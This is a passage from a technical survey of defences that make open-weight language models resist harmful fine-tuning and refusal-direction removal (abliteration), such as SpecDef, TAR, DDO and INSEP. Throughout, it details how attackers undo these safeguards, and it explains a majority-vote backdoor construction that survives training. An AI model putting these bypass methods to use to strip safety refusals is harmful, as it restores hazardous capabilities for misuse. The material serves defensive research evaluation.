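They behave very differently in training. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It records curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. At zero loss, the Hessian here has the rows (*w*₂², *w*₁*w*₂) and (*w*₁*w*₂, *w*₁²). Its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction, is *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 for the first set of weights and about a million for the second.

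Curvature limits how large a training step can be. If the weights are a distance *u* from the optimum in a direction with curvature λ, the gradient is λ*u*, and one step with learning rate η gives

new *u* = (1 − ηλ)*u*

The error shrinks only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ. This limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.000002 at (1000, 0.001). A learning rate of 0.01 is therefore safe at (1, 1), but at (1000, 0.001) it multiplies a small error by about −10,000 at every step.

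A tiny learning rate doesn't always make training slow. Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 2. At (1000, 0.001) the gradient for *w*₂ is −1000, so a single step with η = 0.000001 moves *w*₂ from 0.001 to 0.002 and corrects the output. Training is slow when the model also has to learn something in a direction of ordinary curvature. If λ = 1 in that direction, halving the error takes about 350,000 steps at a learning rate just under 0.000002. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so very small updates can be lost to rounding.

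The attacker can remove the whole problem by dividing *w*₁ by 1000 and multiplying *w*₂ by 1000, which requires no training and leaves every output unchanged.

### Sharpness depends on the parameterization

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved a similar result for networks built from rectified linear units, which compute max(*z*, 0). For any positive α, max(α*z*, 0) = α max(*z*, 0), so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α doesn't change the output.

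This rescaling divides the first layer's gradient by α and its curvature by α², and multiplies the second layer's by the same factors. Dinh and colleagues used this to show that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature is as high as we choose. In deeper networks, the same method can make many directions steep at once.

They were criticising the theory that networks generalize better to new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where the loss changes little nearby. Networks at a flat minimum and a sharp one can compute the same function, so flatness alone can't explain performance on new data. Researchers then proposed measures of sharpness that rescaling doesn't affect. Even with these measures, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found that sharpness was more closely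 related to training settings such as the learning rate than to performance on new data.

Curvature becomes independent of the parameterization if one also adjusts how distance is measured. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) does this by replacing the Hessian *H* with *G*⁻¹*H*, where *G* is the metric, a matrix that defines distances between sets of weights. In the two-weight example, the adjusted metric treats a change of 1000 in the new *w*₁, or 0.001 in the new *w*₂, as equal to a change of 1 in the corresponding old weight. The top curvature is then 2 for both sets of weights. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't make this correction, so rescaling does affect it.

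### Spectral deformation

In their February 2026 paper on convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues turned this effect into a defence. They work with singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on curvature:

top curvature ≥ σ(*A*) · σ₁(*W*) · σ(*C*) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

σ₁(*W*) is the largest singular value of one weight matrix. *A* and *C* are the other factors in one block of the Hessian, σ(*A*) and σ(*C*) are singular values of theirs, and the cosines measure how well the three matrices line up. A model with three weights, *f*(*x*) = *w*₃*w*₂*w*₁*x*, shows why a weight matrix appears in the bound. Its second derivative with respect to *w*₁ and *w*₃ is *w*₂*x*, so a large middle weight makes the surface steep for the other two. If the matrices line up badly, a cosine can be close to zero and the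 bound guarantees very little.

The defence, called SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), takes three steps for each layer it changes:

1. Write the weight matrix as *W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values.
2. Multiply the largest few singular values by a number α. Call the new diagonal matrix *S*, so the inflated weight matrix is *USV*ᵀ.
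3. Insert a new linear layer *U*Σ*S*⁻¹*U*ᵀ directly after it.

Together the two layers compute

(*U*Σ*S*⁻¹*U*ᵀ)(*USV*ᵀ) = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ = *W*

This is the matrix version of replacing 1 × 1 with 1000 × 0.001. In their main experiments, Rosati and colleagues inflated 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The edit needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took under 15 seconds. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most about one point, even when α was one billion.

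### What it did to fine-tuning

The first test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought it above 60% on WMDP biology in 26 to 120 steps, depending on which of five learning rates the attacker used. With SpecDef's α at 10,000, all runs diverged at every learning rate, usually within about 10 steps. A run counted as diverged when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Like SEAM, SpecDef succeeds by leaving the attacker with a damaged model.

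Harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails was harder to stop. Every run diverged at all five learning rates only when α reached a million. A smaller α sometimes helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning took 293 steps on the original model. With α at 1,000, runs ended after an average of 33 steps, with a harmfulness score of 67%, although at least one had diverged.

GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern under LoRA. With α at 10,000, every run diverged. With α at 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, runs ended after 16 steps on average with a score of 67%, compared with 580 steps for the original model. Again, at least one of these runs diverged.

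The two-weight model helps explain this. These attacks used a version of Adam, so larger gradients don't make the first steps larger. Suppose the target is 2 and each weight moves by 0.001 per step. Starting from (1, 1), the output rises by only 0.002 on the first step and needs about 400 steps to reach 2. Starting from (1000, 0.001), it reaches 2 in one step. If each weight moves by 0.01 instead, the first step from (1000, 0.001) overshoots to 11. So a moderate deformation acts like a higher learning rate, and a strong one makes every practical learning rate too high.

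Rosati and colleagues also ran the biology attack on ten earlier methods, including TAR and RepNoise, and all ten failed once the researchers varied the learning rate. At the lowest rate, TAR was still at 31% after about 500 steps. At the other four rates, it passed 60% in 66 to 126 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for the unprotected model. TAR therefore made the attack roughly three to seven times longer, which is a real effect but little extra work for an attacker.

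### How an attacker can undo it

The quickest way to remove SpecDef is to multiply each inflated matrix by the layer inserted after it, which gives back the original *W*. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to hide the extra layers.

Freezing the deformed layers should also work. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a follow-up from October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out that rescaling only frozen weights leaves the gradients of the trainable weights unchanged. An attacker who trains only the other layers, with or without adapters, should therefore see no effect from SpecDef beyond rounding errors. The divergence of GPT-OSS-20B under LoRA may have depended on which layers had adapters.

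A more careful defender might hide the compensation so that there is no obvious pair of layers to merge. The February paper's limit covers this case. Let *M* be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with *n* layers. The attacker can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*)

by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* linear layers, where *k* is a whole number that the attacker chooses. To do this, the attacker writes each matrix as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and replaces it with a product of *k* matrices, each with singular values equal to the *k*-th roots of the originals. No other split into *k* matrices could do better, because the largest singular value of a product is never more than the product of the largest singular values.

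Applied to the weights (1000, 0.001), the method gives these results:

| *k* | Weights after splitting | Layers added | Top curvature | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 and 0.001 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | Two of 31.6 and two of 0.0316 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.001 |
| 3 | Three of 10 and three of 0.1 | 4 | 300 | 0.007 |

The product of all the weights is still 1, so the output's derivative with respect to any weight *w* is 1/*w*, and the top curvature is the sum of 1/*w*² over all the weights. The small weights contribute nearly all of this sum, so splitting only the weight of 1000 would not lower the curvature. The attacker has to split the compensating layers as well.

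This contest favours the attacker. Reducing *M* to a manageable size *r* requires

*k* = log *M* / log *r*

An attacker needs *k* = 6 to reduce a singular value of one million to 10. If the defender squares the original value to one trillion, the attacker needs only *k* = 12.

Rosati and colleagues tried the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with SpecDef applied to one layer. Even with α at a billion, adding three layers let fine-tuning reach 61% on WMDP biology in 30 steps, while adding two was not enough. They also deformed every layer of a 360-million-parameter model. Undoing that defence took about 4 times as many parameters with α at 100,000 and about 10 times as many at ten million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are minor for a small model, but similar ones could prevent someone with a single GPU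 from attacking a 70B model.

Changing the optimizer was a less effective attack than rewriting the weights. Three optimizers designed to cope better with uneven curvature all failed against SpecDef once α was high enough.

### Does the limit cover defences such as TAR?

Rosati and colleagues claim that an informed attacker can efficiently bypass any mechanism that works by slowing the convergence of fine-tuning. Their theorems support a narrower conclusion, and they assume a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions whose first and second derivatives are at most about 1. Rosati and colleagues argue that attention and normalization layers also fit under further assumptions, so these conditions seem reasonable for ordinary language models.

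The definition of the defence is much more restrictive. The defence has to leave the model's function almost unchanged and be able to push the top curvature above any level the defender chooses. The first theorem proves that only the weight matrices can supply unlimited curvature, and the second shows what it takes to reduce their singular values. But a defence can be useful without unlimited curvature. The theorems don't exclude one that makes harmful fine-tuning a thousand times slower through some other part of the network.

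A defence might also slow training without increasing curvature, either by starting the attacker far from any harmful solution or by trapping training at a poor local minimum. Rosati and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models usually end up close to their starting weights, and that poor minima are rare, hard to find and can be escaped by adding noise to the training steps. These are sensible reasons to doubt such defences, but they come from earlier results about other settings and are not a proof.

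TAR falls outside the definition because it changes the function considerably. It also doesn't seem to rely on inflated singular values. Rosati and colleagues found no singular value above about 15 in TAR, RepNoise or several other defended models, and the overall pattern of values closely matched the undefended model's. Splitting layers would therefore gain an attacker little. They write in an appendix that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class", which is hard to reconcile with the broader claim in the main text.

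The appendix proposes a different explanation for the earlier defences. Their training may align the model's activations with directions in which the weight matrices have small singular values. The harmful loss would then be unusually flat, so steps of a normal size would barely change it. To test this, Rosati and colleagues applied a much milder deformation to the defended models, this time as an attack. RepNoise had reached 46% on WMDP biology after 510 steps without the deformation, but reached 63% after about 26 steps with it. TAR had reached 30% after 510 steps, but with the deformation it averaged 51% after about 70, although at least one run diverged.

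This experiment is good evidence that a change of parameterization can weaken these defences, but weaker evidence that flatness caused the resistance. The deformation also cut the undefended model's training from 100 steps to 20, so it may mainly act like a higher learning rate, which had already defeated the defences on its own. Flatness is also a poor explanation for TAR's resistance, since Qi and colleagues found very large gradients at the start of attacks on it.

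### A more general ceiling

The October paper has an argument that does apply to TAR. Let τ(θ) be the number of steps that a particular attack needs when it starts from weights θ, and let *g* be any rewriting that leaves the model's function unchanged. An attacker who can carry out these rewritings can start from whichever version is easiest to train, so the number of steps that a defender can guarantee is at most

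min over *g* of τ(*g*θ)

The argument applies whether or not the defence changed the function, because the attacker rewrites the model that the developer released. But it only sets an upper limit on what the developer can promise. The guarantee could still be strong if every equivalent version of the model were slow to train, and the argument doesn't establish that a TAR-trained model has an equivalent version that trains quickly.

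Rosati and colleagues also work out what rescaling does to plain gradient descent. If an attacker multiplies one group of weights by α and divides another by α, training the new weights is equivalent to training the old ones with two separate learning rates:

first group: η/α²

second group: ηα²

Rescaling can therefore do something that changing a single learning rate cannot, since it speeds up one part of the model while slowing another.

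Transformers can be reparameterized without adding layers. An attention layer compares tokens through the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from another. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves every dot product unchanged. Rosati and colleagues tried this on BERT-Tiny after an unlearning step had removed a skill. Fine-tuning took 280 steps to recover the skill before the rescaling and 25 after it, with the same training batches and range of learning rates. That comparison used a single random seed, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. In other runs, the same kind of rescaling erased the advantage of a model pretrained on filtered data.

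A thorough test of TAR would search over rewritings like these as well as over learning rates and seeds.

### Could a network hold weights that training cannot move?

Trained resistance might seem to suggest that a network could occupy weights from which training can't move it. In a narrow sense, such weights certainly exist. Rosati and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = *abx*, where *x* is 1 or −1 and the target is *x* itself. The loss is ½(*ab* − 1)², and its gradients are

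gradient for *a* = (*ab* − 1)*b*

gradient for *b* = (*ab* − 1)*a*

The model outputs 0 for every input at both (*a*, *b*) = (0, 1) and (0, 0), but gradient descent behaves differently at the two points. At (0, 1) the gradients are −1 and 0, so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives (1, 1), which is exactly right. At (0, 0) both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves. Someone stuck there can set *b* to 1, which changes no output, and then finish in one step. LoRA avoids this problem by starting only one of its two matrices at zero.

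A whole network can also be built to resist plain gradient descent. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest supplier could do this to make a hidden behaviour survive a customer's further training. Three copies of a network run side by side, and a final unit outputs their majority vote. Changing any one weight in the copies can affect only one vote, so the other two still determine the majority. Small changes to the voting unit's own weights don't alter the result either. The derivative of any loss function with respect to each weight is therefore zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, however long it runs.

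The new network is only about three times the size of the original, but someone who looks at its structure can easily remove the protection by deleting two of the copies. The proof also relies on threshold units, which output either 0 or 1 and so have no useful gradient. Language models use smooth functions, and if the final unit averaged the three outputs, a change in one copy would affect the result. Where thresholds remain, an attacker can replace them with smooth approximations when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did with image classifiers.

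Both examples defeat plain gradient descent in one parameterization. Showing that training in general can't move a network would require much more, because whoever controls the training can change the optimizer, the learning rate and the way the weights represent the function. With TAR, changing only the optimizer changed the result. Using Sophia, Rosati and colleagues brought the released model to 62% on WMDP biology in about 86 steps. With Muon, it was still at 30% after 765 steps at two of the three learning rates they tried. Muon also trained the undefended model slowly at those two rates, so the 30% score is weak evidence that TAR's weights are hard to move.

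People deliberately built the obstacles in TAR, SpecDef and the majority-vote network. These cases are good evidence that such obstacles are possible, but they give little reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. Rosati and colleagues even suggest that standard optimizers, together with loss terms that preserve general abilities, tend to prevent extreme singular values.

Natural gradient descent would be an especially informative test because it measures each step by how much the model's predictions change. With very small steps, it follows the same path whichever equivalent weights the model starts from, so rescaling alone could not stop it. The October paper leaves open what a defender could guarantee against such an attack. The February paper tried natural gradient descent on a small network that had to separate points on two intertwined spirals. Accuracy was 62% without SpecDef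 and 59% with it. Guessing gives about 50%, so the method had barely learned the task even without SpecDef. The version tested also included damping, a constant added to keep the calculation stable, which makes the steps depend on the parameterization again.

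## Can defenders train against the other attacks too?

They can, but so far the protection has mostly been limited to the kind of attack they trained against. A developer who finds that LoRA or abliteration breaks a defence can add that attack to those simulated during training and train again. Several groups have done something like this, and their models often resist the added attack and close variants of it, but there is little evidence that they resist other kinds.

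### What TAR's repair showed

An earlier fix to TAR suggests that defenders can train against other attacks too. Tamirisa and colleagues expanded TAR's simulated attacks to include staged ones, which use harmless and hazardous biology text in separate stages. WMDP accuracy after test attacks of that type then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

The model's resistance extended beyond the exact sequence simulated in training. The test attacks ran about eight times as long as the simulated ones and, according to the paper's appendix, used hazardous text first and harmless text second, the reverse of the training order. The repair also helped against the other 24 attacks, lowering average accuracy after them from about 43.8% to 35.7%. These figures come from removing the two staged attacks from the published averages.

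However, LoRA broke the repaired model, and the attacks added to its training still updated all the weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can patch a gap in a model's defense against full-parameter fine-tuning, but weak evidence about attacks that change the model in other ways.

### Adding adapters and more simulations

AntiDote (2026) trains against LoRA. TAR picks its simulated attacks from a fixed list, but AntiDote generates them with a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose output is a set of weights. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Step to the Side* that this network looks at the model's activations and produces a worst-case LoRA adapter, which the model learns to withstand. This should cover more attacks than adding a few LoRA runs would, because the adapters can change as the model does. It could also cover abliteration, since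 projecting out a direction is the same as adding a rank-one adapter to each edited matrix, but only if the hypernetwork produces such adapters during training.

Zloczower and colleagues included AntiDote in a survey of 15 defences but did not attack it, so their paper gives independent evidence about how AntiDote should work but not about how well it resists attacks.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares PATCHER, a defence that scales up the simulated attacks, with a baseline that had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

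| Attack | Baseline | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, then harmful | 44.5% | 63.5% | 30.8% |
| Harmful data, then harmless | 30.2% | 40.9% | 21.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32, lower learning rate | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| LoRA, rank 32, higher learning rate | 67.5% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128, lower learning rate | 8.9% | 12.0% | 10.3% |

PATCHER's additional simulation helped against both staged attacks, by 14 and 8 points. It helped by only 6.5 points against the one LoRA attack here that did serious damage, and the attacker still succeeded on most requests.

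TAR did far worse than the baseline on the staged attacks, at 87.7% and 74.8%. Its developers had patched the version that protects against hazardous knowledge to resist staged attacks, but these tests concern refusal, and the original refusal version of TAR simulated no staged attacks. Defenders evidently can't assume that a patch for one safeguard will protect another.

### Practising without the refusal direction

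Other defenders have applied the same idea to abliteration by removing the refusal direction during training and teaching the model to refuse without it. An early example is ReFAT, from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). The direction changes as the model learns, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from a sample of harmful and harmless instructions. This training penalizes a model that depends entirely on the direction, which pushes it to develop other ways of refusing.

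Outside tests of ReFAT have given mixed results. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a published ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing the refusal direction at run time succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. However, the ReFAT model answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the undefended model answered 94.8%. Brugere and colleagues trained ReFAT themselves with its default settings and found almost no protection on Qwen2.5-7B, where basic abliteration gave a harm score of 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it. Muhamed and colleagues also saw large differences between models. ReFAT protected Yi-1.5-9B, but Mistral-7B and GLM-4-9B still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

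Kuo and colleagues designed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) as an addition to existing defences. Each training step works much like a step of TAR:

1. Estimate a refusal direction at every layer.
2. Try projecting each one out of its own layer, and keep the edit that most improves the model's predictions of harmful answers.
3. At the edited weights, compute the gradient that would make those answers less likely, and apply it to the original weights.
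4. Train the original model to keep refusing.

The table gives results for Gemma 3 1B. Attack success is on BeaverTails, and false refusals are on ordinary Alpaca instructions.

| Existing defence | Abliteration success | With ART | False refusals | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 10% to 20%, which roughly fits the results for the SEAM and TAR models but understates the 44-point drop on the ordinary model. Abliteration still succeeded on about half of the requests or more in every case. When Kuo and colleagues also wrote the start of the model's answer, the attack succeeded on 56% to 68% of requests across the three ART models.

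In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone lowered abliteration success from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning success almost unchanged, at 76.8% compared with 76.6% without it. Learning to refuse without one direction therefore didn't protect the model against further training. Adding ART to TAR improved on TAR alone against both attacks, lowering fine-tuning success from 50.4% to 43.0% and abliteration success from 83% to 67%. Defences can therefore be combined, and each seems to add mainly the protection it was built for.

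### Spreading refusal out

A defender can also try to make refusal depend on more than one direction or one point in the answer. Abliteration works well on ordinary models partly because their refusals are short and alike. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned three models on longer refusals that explain why the request is a problem. This is meant to spread refusal across many positions in the text, so that disrupting the first few words no longer makes the model comply.

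After abliteration, refusal rates fell by at most 10% in these models, compared with 70% to 80% in the originals. This is a large effect for a simple change in the training data, and the researchers report that general performance held up. But the three models are small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the attack was the standard version. Neither Brugere and colleagues nor Muhamed and colleagues included extended refusal in their comparisons, so it has not been put through the harder tests that exposed problems in ReFAT.

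Labunets varied only how refusals begin. In one experiment he paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with sets of made-up refusals, each set using between 1 and 16 different opening words, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B on each set. He stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the copies started from similar refusal rates. Removing the refusal direction then reduced refusals less in the copies that had learned more varied openings.

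Spreading refusal across directions helps only until the attacker removes more of them. Suppose the refusal signal has equal strength in *k* perpendicular directions. Removing *m* of them leaves this share of its squared length:

remaining share = 1 − *m*/*k*

With *k* = 3, removing one direction leaves two thirds of the signal, but removing all three leaves none. In OLMo-2-1B before any of this fine-tuning, Labunets measured stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 for the activations that carry refusal. He left attacks on several directions for later work and noted that they are useful to an attacker only if they don't damage the model. A defence of this kind should probably aim to spread refusal across enough of the directions needed for ordinary answers that removing it would damage the model.

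### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Abliteration depends on a good estimate of the refusal direction, so a defender might try to spoil the estimate. The simplest idea is to rotate the direction before releasing the model. It fails for a reason that a line of algebra makes clear. If the defender applies a rotation *R* to the activations, the mean activation on harmful prompts changes from μ to *R*μ and the mean on harmless prompts from ν to *R*ν. An attacker who estimates the direction on the released model then gets

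*R*μ − *R*ν = *R*(μ − ν)

which is the old direction after the same rotation. Muhamed and colleagues tried a defence of this kind, and attacks succeeded on 68% of requests once the attacker had re-estimated the direction. Rotation only stops someone who uses a direction computed on the original model.

Their own method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model. These neurons respond to the refusal signal by adding a false signal along a decoy direction *u*, perpendicular to the refusal direction *r*. The decoy's strength is close to zero when the strength of the refusal signal, *a*, is well below zero, and grows roughly as *a*² when *a* is large. The decoy is therefore large for harmful prompts and small for harmless ones.

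Suppose the difference between the two averages was *r* and the decoy changes it to *r* + 10*u*. The attacker removes this new direction. A refusal signal that lies purely along *r* then becomes

*r* − (*r* + 10*u*)/101 = 0.99*r* − 0.099*u*

so 99% of its strength along *r* survives. The decoy needs to be well aimed in practice. With random decoy directions, attacks still succeeded 72.3% of the time, so DDO adjusts the directions by gradient descent against a simulated attacker while the rest of the model stays fixed. One such run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

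Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with defences that retrain the model. RR (representation rerouting) pushes activations on harmful prompts away from their original values, and RepBend also reshapes the model's activations. The figures below are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model answers before any attack.

| Defence | Basic removal | Automated search over weight edits | Repeated re-estimation, worst round | Harmless requests answered |
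|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not given | 94.8% |
| RR | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

All four defences appear to work very well against the basic attack. In the repeated version, the attacker estimates a direction, removes it, estimates another on the altered model and continues for up to eight rounds. Every defence failed on more than half of the requests in its worst round. The repeated attack also makes the model's answers worse. After eight rounds, the DDO model scored 5.82 out of 10 on MT-Bench and the ReFAT model scored 4.01, compared with 7.89 for the undefended model before any attack.

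The 65% comes from a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys, while the other DDO figures come from a version with one. Using more groups protects better against an attacker who removes many directions, but it weakens protection against one who removes a single direction, because a fixed amount of decoy strength *B* shared among *k* directions leaves the weakest with at most *B*/√*k*. For example, a total of 10 shared among four directions leaves the weakest with at most 5. In one test of the single-group version, the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 39% when the attacker removed 16 directions instead of one. In another test, going from one group to four raised the success rate of a one-direction attack from 10% to 27%.

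DDO lowers ability only slightly, with MMLU falling from 68.1% to 66.8%, and a further edit to reduce false refusals raised the share of harmless requests answered to 99.2%. But Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker never fine-tunes and doesn't have the model from before DDO. If the original checkpoint is already public, applying DDO to a copy doesn't protect against attackers, because they can download the original.

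### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, weakens the signal that the attacker's estimate relies on. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances within each group, INSEP tries to reduce

separability = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

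With averages of 5 and 1 and variances of 1, the ratio is (5 − 1)²/(1 + 1) = 8. Moving the averages to 3.5 and 2.5 lowers it to 0.5. Halving every activation divides both the top and bottom of the fraction by four, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so the model can't satisfy the objective just by making its activations smaller.

A model could also reach low separability by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which would destroy refusal. INSEP therefore trains the model to reproduce its original refusals and helpful answers, and to refuse even when an attacker has written a compliant opening to its answer. Each round focuses on the prompts that are still easiest to separate. The changes go into a rank-32 adapter, which leaves refusal dependent on whatever the projection can't remove.

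Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including their own, under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth is prefilling. They trained each defence three times on each model and combined safety with usefulness in one score:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − false refusals) × share of MMLU kept

Directness is the share of answers that address the question. Taking the minimum keeps a low rate of false refusals from offsetting gibberish answers. The last three columns give harm on Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

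| Defence | Mean score, all models | Harm, basic abliteration | Harm, automated search | Harm, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

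LAT trains a model to withstand harmful disturbances of its activations. AMRA replaces refusal activations with random ones. Its low harm is misleading because only 54% of this model's answers were coherent under AMRA. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight. ART and ReFAT made Qwen2.5-7B more vulnerable to prefilling than it was with no defence.

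INSEP's lead is large, and it had few side effects on Qwen2.5-7B, where the MMLU score was unchanged and false refusals rose from about 5% to 6%. It also did well against an attack that removes several directions. This is the best evidence so far that a defence can cover a range of weight edits. When Brugere and colleagues scored each model on the harm from its worst attack instead of the average harm, INSEP's score fell by 7%, against an average fall of 36% across the defences.

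The comparison favoured INSEP in some ways. The other defences ran at their published default settings, and tuning them on Qwen2.5-7B raised some scores by up to 0.32. RR rose from 0.46 to 0.76, much closer to INSEP's score but still below it. None of the other defences included training against prefilling. The attacker's prompts also overlapped heavily with INSEP's training prompts, although Brugere and colleagues report that the defence held when an attacker used entirely separate prompts.

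The attacks that the comparison leaves out matter more. None of the five attacks tested uses the repeated re-estimation that did so much damage in the DDO tests. DDO came out in September, too late for Brugere and colleagues to include it. They acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model. They also didn't test fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat, so INSEP may resist abliteration very well and still fail against a short LoRA run.

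### Attackers who know the defence

Zloczower and colleagues argued in May 2026 that defences against malicious fine-tuning have a more basic problem than missing training examples. They sorted the 15 defences in their survey into two strategies. Some, including TAR, RepNoise and AntiDote, try to keep harmful training from making progress. Others, including SEAM, let it progress but try to make the model useless as a result. Both strategies control what happens near the released weights or along the path that the designers expect an attacker to follow, but neither establishes that an attacker can't reach weights that are both harmful and useful by another path.

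They then designed a fine-tuning attack with both strategies in mind and ran it against six of the defences, testing five on three models each and the sixth on a single published model. They did not adjust the attack for each defence. Harmfulness rose on all 16 defended models, by between 0.20 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average general ability changed little on 15 of them (between −0.018 and +0.065) and improved substantially on the other. A second attack, built on a different principle, also broke the one defence they tried it on.

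Some of these results are weaker than others. The rise for Booster on Llama-2-7B was only 0.20, and the result for a defence called VAA on Qwen3-8B varied so much between runs that its standard deviation, 0.285, was larger than its average, 0.239. The paper's discussion also extends the conclusion to TAR, SEAM and RepNoise, which weren't among the six, based on how those defences work. TAR and RepNoise had, however, already failed in other outside tests.

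One attack works on six different defence designs without being tuned to any of them, which is hard to explain as six separate oversights. Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that an adaptive attacker can always recover a harmful ability that is still in the model, however the defence blocks access to it. They haven't proved this, and a defence could in principle make the search take more effort than it is worth. But their attack weakens the argument that developers can patch a defence by adding new attacks to the training simulations, because adding this one would again guard against only one expected route.

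### General resistance or a longer list

Training against more attacks has so far let models resist more of them, often in small families rather than one at a time. TAR's repair helped on average against 24 other attacks, and INSEP's training helped against several ways of estimating and removing refusal directions. Resistance transfers most easily between attacks that search in the same way. It has not transferred reliably from full-parameter fine-tuning to LoRA, and in Kuo and colleagues' tests it did not transfer from abliteration to fine-tuning at all. Hossain and colleagues found that at least one fine-tuning attack succeeded on each defended model they tested, which makes it hard to believe that current defenses block nearly all attacks.

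Training against more attacks can still be worthwhile. Basic abliteration is popular and takes little compute, and a model that resists it will stop people who only know how to run a standard edit. The benefit is smaller against anyone willing to try several methods, especially if that person then shares the result. Patching is also less useful than it is for ordinary software, because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

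The evidence could change if a developer trained one model against full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA and abliteration together, then asked outsiders who know how the defence works to try other attacks. For example, they could try pruning aimed at the safeguard, a search over activations or a combination of attacks.

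## Does missing knowledge survive where trained resistance fails?

A model can't reveal a fact it never learned, so filtering hazardous text out of the training data should protect against abliteration and steering. TAR and SEAM can't offer this protection when they are used to preserve refusals, because they leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, as Kuo and colleagues point out. Filtering is weaker against an attacker who supplies the missing facts. Fine-tuning on hazardous text can teach the model these facts, although this has usually taken longer than restoring knowledge that a model had unlearned. An attacker can also supply them immediately by putting a document in the prompt.

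### Why no edit can supply a missing fact

Suppose the answer *K* to a four-option question is equally likely to be any of the four, and nothing in the training data helps to predict it. The trained weights θ then carry no information about *K*. An attacker who doesn't know the answer either can only calculate new weights from θ and from other material *m* that is just as uninformative:

θ′ = *g*(θ, *m*)

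A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

*I*(*K*; θ′) ≤ *I*(*K*; θ, *m*) = 0

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The edited model will still average 25% on questions of this kind.

The function *g* can be any calculation, such as projecting out a direction, deleting neurons, rounding the weights, rescaling layers or fine-tuning on unrelated text, with or without LoRA. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how the weights are parameterized, since rewriting them in another form is also a choice of *g*. The argument also covers steering, because the attacker computes the steering vector from θ and a set of prompts.

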